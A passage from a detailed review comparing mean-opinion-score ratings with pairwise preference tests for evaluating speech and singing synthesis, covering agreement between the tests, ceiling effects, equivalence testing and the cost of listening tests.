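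Such a sort can select many close pairs. In a follow-up study, *Continual Subjective Evaluation Method of Speech by Merging Sort-based Preference Tests*, Yasuda, Yamagishi and Toda ranked 60 speech systems by testing 216 of their 1,770 pairs. The 60 had the highest MOS of the 175 systems in the VoiceMOS data, so they were closer in quality to begin with. After 65,460 comparisons, only 98 of the 216 pairs, or 45%, differed significantly, compared with 73% in the singing test. A sorting method that ran one pair at a time needed 70 pairs to order 30 of the systems, while MERGE-RANK needed 89 for the other 30. The method that needed fewer pairs was slow in practice because many listeners could not work on different pairs at once.

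The analysis of the singing test also left some of the preference data unused. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, those results are evidence that A is better than B, but the binomial test for A and B doesn't use them. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, use a Bradley-Terry model to estimate all the systems' strengths jointly. With this method, each comparison would provide evidence about several pairs, as a rating does, which would probably have raised the preference test's count.

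The MOS test had its own disadvantage, because its listeners also heard 24 generally lower-scoring systems from a harder task. Cooper and Yamagishi found that good systems are harder to tell apart when a test also contains many poor ones. The preference test included only the 27 systems from the easier task.

On the other hand, only the MOS test had English listeners. Huang and colleagues were surprised to find that these listeners separated the systems on naturalness about as well as Japanese listeners did with three times as many ratings. With the same number of ratings from Japanese listeners alone, the MOS test would probably have found fewer than 59 differences.

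The significance testing also differed between the two methods. In the MOS test, each listener rated sets containing one clip from every system, but the Mann-Whitney test does not use this pairing. A paired test would probably have found more than 59 significant differences.

Clustering the standard errors by listener would probably widen them more for the preference test than for the MOS test. Preference listeners answered an average of 78 questions each, and the number of unsettled pairs shrinks as the sort progresses, until the last merge has only one at a time. A listener who arrived then could have judged the same two systems many times. In the MOS test, most listeners rated each system only once or twice, though the 40 English listeners each rated every system about three times.

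The significance tests were lenient for both methods. Yasuda and Toda used one-sided tests at the 5% level but accepted a winner in either direction, so two equal systems would produce a significant result about 10% of the time. Under a two-sided 5% test, between 6 and 11 of the 61 preference results would lose significance; the published win rates are rounded, so an exact count isn't possible. A Bonferroni correction for 83 pairs would leave about 30 significant. The number of significant MOS results would also fall from 59, but the individual ratings would be needed to tell which method would lose more.

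Some of these differences favor one test and some favor the other, and none is large enough on its own to explain the result. A pooled analysis of the preferences could plausibly close the gap of five pairs, but it is much less likely to make up for the extra clips.

### Could chance produce nine reversals?

In nine pairs, both tests found a significant difference but named opposite winners. Random error alone is very unlikely to do that so often.

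If two systems are equally natural, each test has a 10% chance of producing a false winner. Both tests do so 1% of the time, and in half of those cases their winners differ. Even if all 83 pairs were exact ties, the expected number of reversals would be 83 × 0.005, or about 0.4. Real differences make reversals even rarer, provided that the tests are about equally sensitive. If one test always found the true winner and the other could barely detect a difference, the expected number could approach four. That assumption is extreme, because the two methods found similar numbers of differences (61 and 59).

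Reversals are more likely when answers from the same listener tend to be similar. If this similarity increased the noise in both tests by a factor of 1.67, as in Google's preference tests, each test would produce a false winner about a third of the time when two systems were equal. If all 83 pairs were exact ties, there would be about four reversals. But only 30 of the pairs had a win rate between 45% and 55%. Counting only those as near-ties lowers the expected number to between one and two.

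The rate of nine reversals out of 47 overstates how often the two tests conflict in general. The algorithm tested more than the minimum of 60 pairs because some results contradicted the MOS order, so the sample contains more disagreements than a random selection would. Still, most of the nine reversals probably reflect a real difference in what the two groups of listeners heard or valued, rather than chance.

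The natural recordings probably account for some of them. In the preference test, the target singers' own recordings lost to four converted voices, winning 26% of comparisons with T23, 35% with T06, 40% with T07 and 44% with T16. In the MOS test, Japanese listeners rated T23, T07 and T02 above the natural recordings on average, while English listeners rated no system above them. An all-Japanese panel was therefore more likely to choose a converted voice over a real one.

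The listeners' language can't be the whole explanation. The two groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.985. Both groups also rated the natural recordings significantly above T16, which beat the target singers' recordings in the preference test. T16 also won 58% of its comparisons with T02, although both groups had rated T02 about as highly as the natural recordings or higher. Both results are probably among the nine reversals.

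The design of the MOS test may have contributed. Each page also asked whether the clip and a natural recording came from the same singer, so listeners kept hearing the real voice while rating naturalness. They may have come to treat the real singer as the standard. Listeners in the preference test had no such reference and may have chosen the cleaner or better-sung clip. Yasuda and Toda could test this by adding a natural reference to the comparisons or by removing the similarity question from the ratings.

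Yasuda and Toda suggest using preference tests to check MOS results, because preferences are generally considered more reliable. This experiment cannot settle which test was right about the nine pairs, because naturalness has no correct answer apart from what listeners report. A useful next step would be to repeat both tests on those pairs with one group of listeners and the same instructions. If the reversals persisted, the cause would be the act of comparing rather than a difference in listeners.

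## How often do the two tests pick the same winner?

In the experiment with 27 singing systems, the two tests picked the same winner in 38 (81%) of the 47 pairs for which both found a significant difference. This figure is hard to generalise. The sorting algorithm selected more of the difficult pairs, which lowers it, but leaving out non-significant results removes the closest pairs, which raises it. Most other researchers who have run both tests compare whole rankings, and two rankings can be almost the same even when they have different systems in first place.

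### Rank correlation and winner agreement

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a system's places in the two rankings, and there are n systems, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n)

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Measuring winner agreement only requires counting the pairs that both tests put in the same order.

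Suppose that two tests rank ten invented systems like this:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| Preference test | B | A | D | C | F | E | H | G | J | I |

Each system moves exactly one place between the two rankings, so the tests disagree about which system is best. The sum of d² is 10, which gives a correlation of 1 − 60/990, or 0.94. The tests put 40 of the 45 pairs in the same order, so winner agreement is 89%. But the preference test reverses five of the nine pairs of neighbours in the MOS ranking, and these are the pairs that matter to a researcher who wants to know whether a new model beats a close rival.

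The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If the only change were A dropping from first place to fourth, the correlation would be slightly lower, at 0.93, but winner agreement would rise to 93%. Spearman's formula squares each change in rank, so one long fall lowers the correlation more than several short ones. Kendall's rank correlation, or τ, avoids this. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in different orders. Without ties, winner agreement is therefore (1 + τ)/2.

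Many papers report only Spearman's ρ. If the systems' scores in the two tests jointly follow a bell curve, a rough conversion is

winner agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π

with the angles in radians. A correlation of 0.5 then corresponds to 67% agreement, 0.75 to 78% and 0.93 to 89%.

Agreement can be lower than this if ties count as a separate outcome. In *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) studied programs that predict listeners' MOS for speech enhancement, the removal of noise and other damage from recordings. On a set of 23 systems, the best program's scores had a rank correlation of 0.938 with the human scores, but the program was right about only 76.8% of pairs. Two other programs had correlations of 0.902 and 0.755 but nearly equal accuracy, about 73%. The researchers treated any gap of up to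 0.125 points as a tie, so a program was wrong if it picked a winner where listeners had found none. Some of the best program's errors must be of this kind rather than outright reversals.

### Naturalness and style in the 2025 singing challenge

Violeta and colleagues ran both kinds of test for the 2025 Singing Voice Conversion Challenge, in which systems had to change how a person sings, for example by adding vibrato or making the voice breathy, while keeping the singer recognisable. They collected 480 ratings per system in a MOS test of naturalness, then ran preference tests with MERGE-RANK, the sorting algorithm from the 27-system experiment. The MOS test mixed the contest's two tasks, which used different singers, but the preference tests kept the tasks separate so that listeners always compared versions of the same singer.

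For naturalness, the two tests' rankings had a correlation of 0.930, and only four systems changed position. By the rough conversion, the tests would name the same winner in about 89% of pairs. Violeta and colleagues note that the entries varied widely in quality, which made naturalness easy to judge.

The correlation of 0.930 is lower than two swaps between neighbours would produce. Counting natural singing, the listening tests covered 15 systems for one task and 11 for the other, and even with 11 systems, two such swaps would leave the correlation at 0.98. Either some systems moved several places, or the 0.930 was calculated from pooled win rates from the two preference tests, which are not on a common scale because the systems faced different opponents.

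Agreement was lower for singing style, where the correlation was 0.746, which corresponds to the same winner in roughly 78% of pairs. However, this figure compares a preference test with an XAB similarity test, not a MOS test. In the XAB test, listeners heard a converted clip (X), the singer's original style (A) and the target style (B), and said whether X was closer to A or B and how sure they were. In the preference test, listeners heard clips from two systems and chose the one closer to the target style.

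Violeta and colleagues explain how the two tests can pick different winners. Listeners in the preference test choose the clip closer to the target style, while those in the similarity test judge whether a single clip is closer to the target or the original. If we could measure the distance between styles, system 1's clip might be 2 units from the target and 2.5 from the original, and system 2's clip 3 units from the target and 6 from the original. System 1 should win the preference test because its clip is closer to the target. But that clip is almost as close to the original, so listeners in the similarity test will often hesitate or choose the original. System 2 gets the better similarity score because its clip is much further from the original than from the target.

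The preference test has a different weakness. Listeners who are asked about style may choose the clip that sounds better in some other way, and the correlations with the other tests suggest that they did:

| Style scores from | Correlation with naturalness (MOS) | Correlation with naturalness (preference) | Correlation with singer identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity test | 0.170 | 0.192 | 0.632 |
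| Preference test | 0.476 | 0.537 | 0.733 |

Violeta and colleagues worry mainly that listeners confused the singer's style with the singer's identity. Confusion with naturalness is at least as much of a concern, since the naturalness correlations in the table rose far more. It may also be that the systems best at style really were more natural, and that the similarity test failed to detect this. The researchers conclude that neither method is strictly better for judging style.

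### Thirty years of similar rankings

Salza (1996), in *MOS and Pair Comparison Combined Methods for Quality Evaluation of Text-to-Speech Systems*, reports 2,880 ratings and 720 comparisons of three Italian systems by 18 listeners. The results of the two methods agreed well, and Salza took this as a validation of the MOS. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so matching rankings alone would be weak evidence of agreement.

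Vazquez Alvarez and Huckvale (2002), in *The reliability of the ITU-t p.85 standard*, compared six English text-to-speech systems on four types of text and in two sessions. This is a harder test of agreement, because six systems can be ranked in 720 ways. Their rating test followed an ITU standard for synthetic speech, in which listeners rate each passage on several scales, such as pronunciation and listening effort. Simple pair comparisons produced almost the same ranking but with far less variability, which made it possible to establish significant differences between systems even across types of text.

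More recent studies also find broad agreement. Wells and colleagues ran new MOS, AB and best-worst tests on clips from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, comparing the pattern of results, listeners' speed and how much listeners liked each test. They conclude that the three tests are broadly equally valid. Despite its simplicity, the MOS test may not be the fastest or easiest for listeners. Best-worst scaling has theoretical advantages, but listeners seemed to like it less. The 2013 systems often differed clearly in quality, so these clips may have been easier to rank than clips from current systems.

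In *Subjective Evaluation of Text-to-Speech Models*, Kayyar Lakshminarayana, Dittmar and colleagues (2023) deliberately included a close contest. They compared ordinary ratings with ranking by elimination, in which the listener hears several versions of a clip and repeatedly removes the worst until only the best remains. Ranking five versions implicitly gives ten pairwise preferences. They combined the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings.

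The systems were all copies of a single text-to-speech model, saved at different points between 5,000 and 500,000 training steps. One test used four clearly different copies, and another added a fifth that sounded close to the best. Ratings and elimination gave statistically similar results in both tests. But similar results are easier to obtain when most of the systems are far apart in quality, and one close pair among the ten in the five-copy test has little effect on an overall comparison.

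Minixhofer and colleagues published MOS and comparison MOS results for 20 text-to-speech systems. Leaving out three pairs with a tied score, the two tests put 164 of 187 pairs of systems (88%) in the same order. E2-TTS ranked first on MOS, while Vevo ranked first on comparison MOS. The same listeners took both tests, but in the comparison test they always compared a system with a human recording, never with another system.

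### Close contests and different listeners

Two tests of the same pair will sometimes disagree even if both measure the same thing. Suppose the two invented systems get 100 ratings each and are compared 100 times. If B's true MOS is 0.2 points higher than A's and its true win rate is 58%, B will get the higher MOS in 92% of tests and win the preference test in 95%. B will win both tests 87% of the time and A will win both less than 1% of the time, so the winners will match in about 88% of cases. The table repeats the calculation for other MOS gaps, assuming that the win rate moves away from 50% in proportion to the gap.

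| True MOS gap | True win rate | B leads in the MOS test | B leads in the preference test | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% | 64% | 66% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 76% | 79% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 92% | 95% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 66% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

When two systems' mean opinion scores differ by 0.05 points, the two tests pick the same winner barely more than half the time. A reversal between such systems is not evidence that the methods conflict. The agreement rate therefore depends on how many close pairs a study contains, and a rate of 88% from one set of systems can't be compared directly with 81% from another.

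The test format can affect the results when clips are nearly identical. *Analysing Deep Learning-Spectral Envelope Prediction Methods for Singing Synthesis* (2019) describes a singing study in which preferences were less clear in the MOS test than in the comparison test. MOS listeners heard five nearly identical versions of a recording. The researchers suggest that listeners may have noticed differences but still given all five the same rating, whereas the comparison test explicitly asked them to favour one. The confidence intervals were also wide because few people took part.

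The table also assumes independent judgments. If the noise grew by the same factors as in Google's repeated tests (2.83 for MOS and 1.67 for preferences), the chance that the two tests pick the same winner for a gap of 0.2 would fall from 88% to about 63%.

The two tests should pick the same winner more often when the same listeners take both, because the same tastes then affect both results. Using one group helps show whether rating and comparing lead to different answers, but agreement between the tests does not show that other listeners would choose the same system.

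### Different questions, different winners

A researcher who asks about naturalness in one test and preference in the other has changed two things at once. Sityaev, Knill and Burrows (2006), in *Comparison of the ITU-T P.85 Standard to Other Methods*, put several questions to American listeners about three commercial text-to-speech systems:

| Question | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
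| Naturalness, from 1 to 10 | **6.0** | 4.5 | lowest |
| Overall quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | **3.54** | 3.05 |
| Acceptable in a product such as car navigation? | 59% | **78%** | 51% |
| Do you personally like the voice? | **62%** | 42% | 14% |

The difference between naturalness and overall quality may come from the material, because listeners rated naturalness on single sentences and quality on longer passages of travel directions. The material can't explain the difference between the last two rows, because the same ten people answered both questions about the same passages. They liked A's voice best but thought B more suitable for a product. The sample is small, but the gaps are large, at around 20 points in opposite directions.

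Girard and colleagues tested the effect of the question more thoroughly in their customer-service study. They took 120 replies that actors had improvised as service representatives and had the six commercial systems speak the same words. In each trial, a listener heard the caller's previous remark and then two versions of the reply, all through a simulated telephone line. One group judged human-likeness, and the other chose whom to talk to. Both groups heard the same trials, and some listeners heard each comparison in one order while others heard it in reverse, so neither the clips nor their order could explain a difference between the groups.

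The results below give each system's estimated chance of being chosen over an average system.

| System | Sounds more like a real person | Would prefer to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The changes for Rime, Deepgram and Google were statistically significant, but the change for ElevenLabs was not. Of the other two systems, Cartesia came first or nearly first on both questions, and OpenAI came last on both. From these figures, the Bradley-Terry model that Girard and colleagues used predicts that Rime would win about 81% of its comparisons with Google on human-likeness but only half on preference. ElevenLabs would win 46% of its comparisons with Deepgram on human-likeness and 70% on preference.

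The researchers tested and rejected the possibility that the two questions gave different results only because listeners answered one more consistently (p < 0.001). That would have scaled all the differences between systems by the same factor without changing their order. Some of the divergence seems to come from intonation. Under both questions, listeners tended to choose faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, but more varied pitch helped a system only when they were choosing whom to talk to.

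In a second experiment, 199 other listeners compared the systems with the actors' original recordings. They chose the system in 19% of trials when asked which agent sounded more like a real person, and in 36% when asked which they would rather talk to. On the second question, they chose Cartesia in 49% of its trials, about as often as the actors.

Both of these questions were asked in preference tests, so a change of wording alone can reverse the winner. When a naturalness MOS and a general preference test disagree about a system, researchers can't tell whether the format caused the disagreement until they ask the same question in both formats.

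### Can a MOS stand in for a preference?

Developers of automatic judges rely on the two tests agreeing. They need thousands of labelled pairs to train a program that predicts which of two clips listeners will prefer, and public collections of real comparisons are scarce. *Universal Preference-Score-based Pairwise Speech Quality Assessment* (2025) describes a common way to avoid the cost of collecting more. Researchers pair clips that already have a MOS and label the higher-scoring one as preferred.

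Fan and Williamson (2026), in *PrefSQA*, argue that such labels are too noisy, because they carry over the noise in the ratings and add the differences between the two kinds of test. They trained a program on several collections of pairs and measured how often it predicted the labels of pairs it had not seen:

| Origin of the labels | Collection | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MOS | NISQA | 83.8% |
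| MOS | SOMOS, same sentence | 73.2% |
| MOS | SOMOS, different sentences | 74.7% |
| Known level of added noise | CHiLi, same sentence | 96.3% |
| Known level of added noise | CHiLi, different sentences | 90.4% |
| Listeners' direct choices | SpeechEval | 84.3% |
| Listeners' direct choices | SpeechJudge | 68.2% |

Accuracy was highest on the simulated CHiLi labels, which are free of human error because the researchers added the background noise themselves and labelled the clip with less noise as better. The table shows no such advantage for direct choices. One of the two direct-choice collections was about as predictable as NISQA, and the other was harder to predict than either version of SOMOS. Even a large difference would not have shown which labels had fewer errors, because the collections contain different clips and different kinds of damage, and nobody labelled the same pairs in both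 ways.

Fan and Williamson also argue that noisy labels hide real differences between programs. Their program and its closest competitors scored within two percentage points of each other on the MOS-derived pairs but differed by up to ten points on CHiLi. The results on direct choices only partly support this argument, because the same programs were about seven points apart on SpeechJudge but less than three apart on SpeechEval.

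They also argue that errors cluster where the two clips have similar scores. After adjusting for the number of pairs at each gap, about half of the errors on the MOS-derived pairs occurred at gaps below 0.3 to 0.45 points. Labels are most likely to be wrong at small gaps, but small differences are also hard to predict when the labels are accurate. On CHiLi, where the labels were correct, the program still made most of its mistakes when the noise levels were close.

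The number of judgments behind each label may matter more than which test produced it. In the data that Kusunoki and colleagues used, eight listeners rated each clip. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and one clip is truly better by 0.3 points, the MOS-derived label will be right about 73% of the time. A label from one direct comparison, if that is as noisy as comparing two single ratings, will be right about 58% of the time. A majority vote of about 13 comparisons would be needed to match the label from the 16 ratings.

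## Does the choice of test matter more when speech is close to human quality?

Many current systems earn mostly 4s and 5s on the five-point MOS scale. Listeners can't rate a clip above 5 ("excellent"), so a clip that is slightly better than an excellent one gets the same score, and the averages of good systems end up close together, which is called the ceiling effect. Cooper and colleagues say there is abundant evidence that the usual MOS test of naturalness has become saturated. A preference test has no top score, so listeners can still choose between two excellent clips.

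### What the ceiling hides

Suppose that the developers of the invented systems A and B improve both by the same amount. Listeners' impressions still follow bell curves with a spread of 1 point, and B is still 0.2 points ahead, but most impressions are now good enough for a 5:

| Mark | Improved A | Improved B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (excellent) | 78.8% | 84.1% |
| 4 (good) | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| 3 (fair) | 3.3% | 2.2% |
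| 2 (poor) | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 (bad) | 0% | 0% |
| **MOS** | **4.75** | **4.82** |

The MOS gap has shrunk from 0.2 points to 0.07 because both clips would earn a 5 in two-thirds of pairs, and those ratings would not show which clip the listener liked better. In a direct comparison, listeners would choose B 55.6% of the time, as often as before the improvement.

When speech is close to human quality, a MOS test needs about twice as many ratings to detect the gap between systems, roughly 800 per system instead of 392. The gap is a third as large, which would take almost nine times as many ratings if their spread stayed at 1 point. But ratings also bunch up near the top of the scale, which reduces their spread to about 0.5 points.

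In the middle of the scale, the MOS test needed 784 clips and the forced-choice test needed 1,240. Near the ceiling, the number of clips the MOS test needs doubles to about 1,600. The forced-choice test still needs 1,240, so it now needs fewer clips than the MOS test, even if a comparison is exactly as noisy as two ratings.

### Ratings of very good systems

*MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) compared ordinary ratings with two methods that give listeners something to judge each clip against. One was the standard MUSHRA test. In the other, the new MUSHRA-1S, listeners heard one codec at a time alongside the original recording and a low-quality anchor. The study tested speech codecs on 100 clean recordings, with listeners from Prolific.

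One experiment compared four codecs that were still in development. Ordinary ratings and both MUSHRA methods showed significant differences between four of the six pairs, and none separated Model B from Model C. Both MUSHRA methods also separated Model C from Model D with only six responses per recording, but the ordinary ratings did not, even with eight. In another experiment, with four high-quality codecs, ordinary ratings could not separate any codec from the one closest to it in quality.

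This is some evidence that single ratings lose sensitivity near the top, but neither MUSHRA method is a preference test, and their advantage could come from the finer scale or the reference recording. A reference is also more useful for codecs, which are supposed to reproduce an original exactly, than for text-to-speech, where one sentence has many good readings. The choice of anchor also changed a ranking in MUSHRA-1S, where one high-quality codec, Stablecodec, scored below another, ESC, when the anchor was poor and above it when the anchor was better. Lechler and Balić could not fully explain the reversal.

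Ordinary ratings can still rank good systems consistently if the test leaves out the bad ones, because of the range-equalising bias. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested programs that predict MOS against Cooper and Yamagishi's "zoomed-in" ratings of the best 46 and best 23 of 187 systems. The programs could be trained on the original ratings of all 187. On the best 23, the seven teams' rankings correlated with the listeners' ranking at 0.51 to 0.95, and the organisers' own program reached 0.61.

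Most of the programs did poorly, but the 0.95 suggests that the new ratings must contain a fairly stable order, since no program can predict random noise. The ratings were already public, so the organisers hid where they came from to prevent cheating. However, the rated systems were the best in a collection that goes back to at least 2010, and few would count as nearly human today.

Newer models' scores are closer together. In *Iterate to Differentiate*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to rate 11 open models that copy a voice from a short sample. The average naturalness scores ran from 3.81 to 4.30, and six models were within 0.07 points of each other. A MOS test with about 500 ratings per model, as in the 27-system singing experiment, would usually miss differences that small. The upper limit of the rating scale probably doesn't fully explain the close scores, because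 averages near 4 leave room for higher ratings. The six models may have sounded about equally good.

The researchers then repeatedly fed each model its own output as the new voice sample. By the tenth round, naturalness scores ranged from 1.31 to 3.79. CosyVoice2 had fallen from 4.08 to 2.95, and F5-TTS from 4.10 to 1.43. The models were easy to tell apart with the same kind of rating test once they differed enough, though few users need a model that can repeatedly clone a voice from its own output.

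### Claims of human quality in a common test

Minixhofer and colleagues' 20 systems included three whose developers had reported parity with human speech, meaning a MOS or CMOS within 0.05 points of the human recordings. The developers of four others had reported scores above the human ones. Minixhofer and colleagues put all of them through the same MOS and comparison tests, in which the human recordings had a MOS of 3.70:

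| System | Developers' result against human speech | MOS | CMOS against human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2-TTS | Equal | 3.41 | −0.23 |
| HierSpeech++ | Equal | 3.08 | −0.86 |
| NaturalSpeech 2 | Equal | 2.05 | −1.42 |
| MaskGCT | Better | 3.28 | −0.17 |
| F5-TTS | Better | 3.33 | −0.34 |
| StyleTTS 2 | Better | 3.01 | −0.66 |
| ParlerTTS | Better | 2.39 | −1.19 |
| Vevo | Worse | 3.36 | +0.08 |

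All seven systems that were claimed to match or beat human speech scored below the human recordings in both tests. The original results could still be right. The tested versions of E2-TTS and NaturalSpeech 2 were built by other programmers, and Minixhofer and colleagues had to modify ParlerTTS to make it copy voices. The test material also included noisy recordings, YouTube videos and children's speech. On clean audiobook speech alone, E2-TTS had a CMOS of −0.02, which matches its developers' claim.

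Comparison tests are not always more sensitive than MOS near human quality. Vevo's MOS was 0.34 points below that of the human recordings, a gap of more than four standard errors if ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, but listeners in the comparison test rated the two about equal. The two tests differed most on children's speech, where Vevo's MOS was 3.22 against 3.96 for real children, but its CMOS was only −0.03.

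The design of the MOS test probably made this difference easier to detect. Every page included a human version of the sentence, so listeners could compare the clips while they rated them. The human recordings also received about five times as many ratings as each system, which made their average more precise. Human speech averaged 3.70, so scores were not crowded at the top of the scale. The ceiling effect depends on the ratings listeners give, and a system can be close to human quality without scoring close to 5.

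### When listeners cannot hear a difference

The usual argument for relative tests starts with the limits of the MOS. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Responsible Evaluation for Text-to-Speech* that its coarse scale hides differences between the best systems. A listener who compares two clips does not have to fit them onto five labels. But Yang and colleagues also find CMOS and MUSHRA lacking in sensitivity and consistency, and point to newer methods such as an audio Turing test, in which listeners judge whether a voice is human.

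Listeners who hear no difference between two clips can only guess when forced to choose. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 2,700 pairs of clips from four commercial systems, with 15 votes on each pair. Every system received between 49% and 51% of the votes. When the researchers split the 15 voters at random into two groups, the groups' majorities agreed on only 53% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance and 81% for a collection of older, more flawed speech.

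Listeners would agree roughly 53% of the time if their true preferences on a typical pair were split 56 to 44. Listeners seem to have slight preferences between particular clips, which cancel out when averaged over a whole system. A researcher would need about 19,600 independent comparisons to detect a win rate of 51%, and few users would care about a difference that small.

An even split in a preference test does not prove that two systems sound the same, because listeners may hear a difference and not mind it, or they may have opposite tastes. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) therefore tested separately whether listeners could hear a difference and which version they preferred. They used human recordings from which four programs had removed noise, so their numbers may not apply to generated speech.

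In the discrimination test, 92 volunteers heard three clips, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. They were right in 70% of trials, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. In the preference test, they chose which of two clips they would rather have for everyday listening, or said they had no preference. They stated a preference in 68% of trials. Listeners could tell the output of one program, MambAttention, from the clean originals more often than chance, but on average they liked the two equally.

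Jepsen and Jensen note that listeners stated a preference slightly less often than they found the odd clip. But the 70% of trials in which they found it include lucky guesses. If people who hear no difference guess correctly a third of the time, listeners heard a difference in about 55% of trials. They stated a preference more often than that, so some preferences were probably guesses, even with a "no preference" button. The odd-one-out task may also be harder, because listeners have to remember three clips.

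As Girard and colleagues found, preference and realism can diverge in generated speech too. Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *The State Of TTS*, asked 135 people whether single clips came from a human or a machine. The developers of StyleTTS 2 had reported a CMOS of +0.28 against human recordings from LJSpeech, a collection of narrated speech. On the same collection, listeners in the 2025 study took StyleTTS 2 for human 61% of the time and the real recordings 78% of the time. On conversational speech, XTTS scored slightly higher than the human recordings in a MUSHRA test (76.6 against 74.8), but listeners took it for human only 42% of the time, compared with 71% for the recordings. Two commercial systems, PlayHT and ElevenLabs, passed as human about as often as real people did.

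Listeners can evidently give high scores to a voice they recognise as synthetic. The instructions to look for robotic voices, odd pauses and other typical faults may have widened the difference. Listeners also mistook many real recordings for synthetic ones, so a result from single clips means little without a score for human recordings from the same test. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) uses a paired version in which listeners hear a real recording and a synthetic clip of the same sentence and pick the real one. Listeners who cannot tell them apart will be right half the time.

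### How to show that two systems are equal

If listeners prefer a synthetic voice in 47 of 100 comparisons with human recordings, the result is not significantly different from an even split, but the voice's true win rate could still be as low as 37%. Similarly, a non-significant MOS gap doesn't establish that the voice matches human quality.

An equivalence test requires positive evidence that any difference is small. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, as in the rule proposed in *Hearing's Blind Spots*. For a preference test, this might be a win rate between 45% and 55%. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a true win rate of 45% or less and the other to rule out 55% or more. If both succeed, the systems are equivalent within the margin. A quicker way to do this is to check whether the whole 90% confidence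 interval lies between 45% and 55%.

With 47 wins out of 100, that interval runs from 39% to 55%, so the voice fails. With 940 wins out of 2,000, the win rate is still 47% but the interval runs from 45.2% to 48.8%, so the voice passes. It is also significantly worse than human speech in an ordinary test. Both conclusions are correct because the difference is real but smaller than the margin.

If two systems are truly equal, the number of comparisons needed for 80% power is

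n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / margin²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level, and 1.28 replaces the earlier 0.84 because both tests have to succeed. A margin of five percentage points requires about 860 comparisons. For MOS, with a spread of 1 point and independent ratings, a margin of 0.1 points requires about 1,700 ratings per system, and the 0.05-point margin in Minixhofer and colleagues' definition of parity would require about 6,850.

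Near the top of the scale, an equivalence margin in MOS points can be too wide. The improved versions of A and B differ by only 0.07 points, so a large enough test would show them to be equivalent within 0.1, although the same difference in quality would be 0.2 points in the middle of the scale. In a preference test, B's true win rate of 55.6% is outside the margin of 45% to 55%. A claim that two excellent systems are equal is therefore more convincing if it is based on a win rate.

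By this standard, the four commercial systems that Asonitis and colleagues studied are probably equivalent to one another. Even if the 15 votes on each pair gave only as much information as one vote, the 90% interval for each system's share would extend about two percentage points either way. The comparisons don't show whether any of the systems equals human speech, because the pairs contained no human recordings.

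Careless listeners can make any two systems look equivalent, since random answers also produce a win rate of 50%. A researcher can guard against this by mixing in pairs with a known, subtle difference and checking that listeners detect it. Cooper and colleagues also suggest using difficult sentences, or clips chosen for their acoustic differences, to make any differences easier to hear.

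## What does each test cost as the number of systems grows?

The cost of a listening test is roughly the number of judgments, times the time each one takes, times the hourly pay, plus the cost of screening listeners and replacing bad answers. Adding systems raises the cost of a preference test more than that of a MOS test, because a MOS test needs ratings for each system, while a preference test needs comparisons for each pair of systems. Five systems make 10 pairs, and twenty make 190.

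### Time and pay

In *Testing the Testers* (2025), a study of platforms that test voice assistants, listeners on Prolific took about twice as long as the audio to complete a task. Clips in the MUSHRA tests by Lechler and colleagues averaged 6.4 seconds. At twice the audio length, rating one such clip would take about 13 seconds, and comparing two would take about 26.

For such short clips, this probably overstates the cost of comparing, because listeners spend part of the time deciding and clicking, which they do only once per judgment. If that part takes 6.4 seconds in either test, a comparison takes 19 seconds, 1.5 times as long as a rating. In general, if a comparison costs r times as much as a rating, a preference test of two systems is cheaper than a rating test when its noise per clip is below √(4/(πr)) times the rating noise. When r is 1.5, the limit is 0.92, between the earlier limits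 of 0.80 for equal numbers of clips and 1.13 for equal numbers of judgments.

The test page can add time as well. *SpeechSplice* (2026), a paper on correcting mispronounced words, put two seconds of silence between the clips of a pair and disabled the answer buttons until both had played. Some listeners also replay clips many times. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which collected 4,027 comparisons of generated music, the median playing time per clip was 13.5 seconds but the mean was 22.8 seconds. A researcher who pays by the hour and budgets from the median would underestimate the listening time by about 40%.

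Hourly pay varies far more than the time per judgment. *HIFI++* (Andreev, Alanov and colleagues, 2022) reported average wages of $2.50 to $4 an hour, well above the minimum wage where its listeners lived. More recent studies paid several times as much. On Prolific, *SpeechOp* (2025) paid listeners $15 an hour and Broukhim and colleagues paid $12. *AudioCALM* (2026) aimed for $15 but paid about $16.40 because the median listener finished in 22 minutes. *Ready to Speak* (2026) paid £12 per session, or about £18 an hour. Prolific's minimum is $8 an hour, according to *SpeechSplice*. That study also recruited Japanese listeners on Lancers, at more than twice Tokyo's minimum wage of ¥1,226.

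If each clip takes 13 seconds, 12,000 clips take about 43 hours. Paying listeners for that time costs about $640 at $15 an hour, but $110 to $170 at the wages in *HIFI++*. The listeners' location can therefore affect the cost more than the choice of test. These amounts exclude the crowdsourcing site's commission.

### Screening listeners

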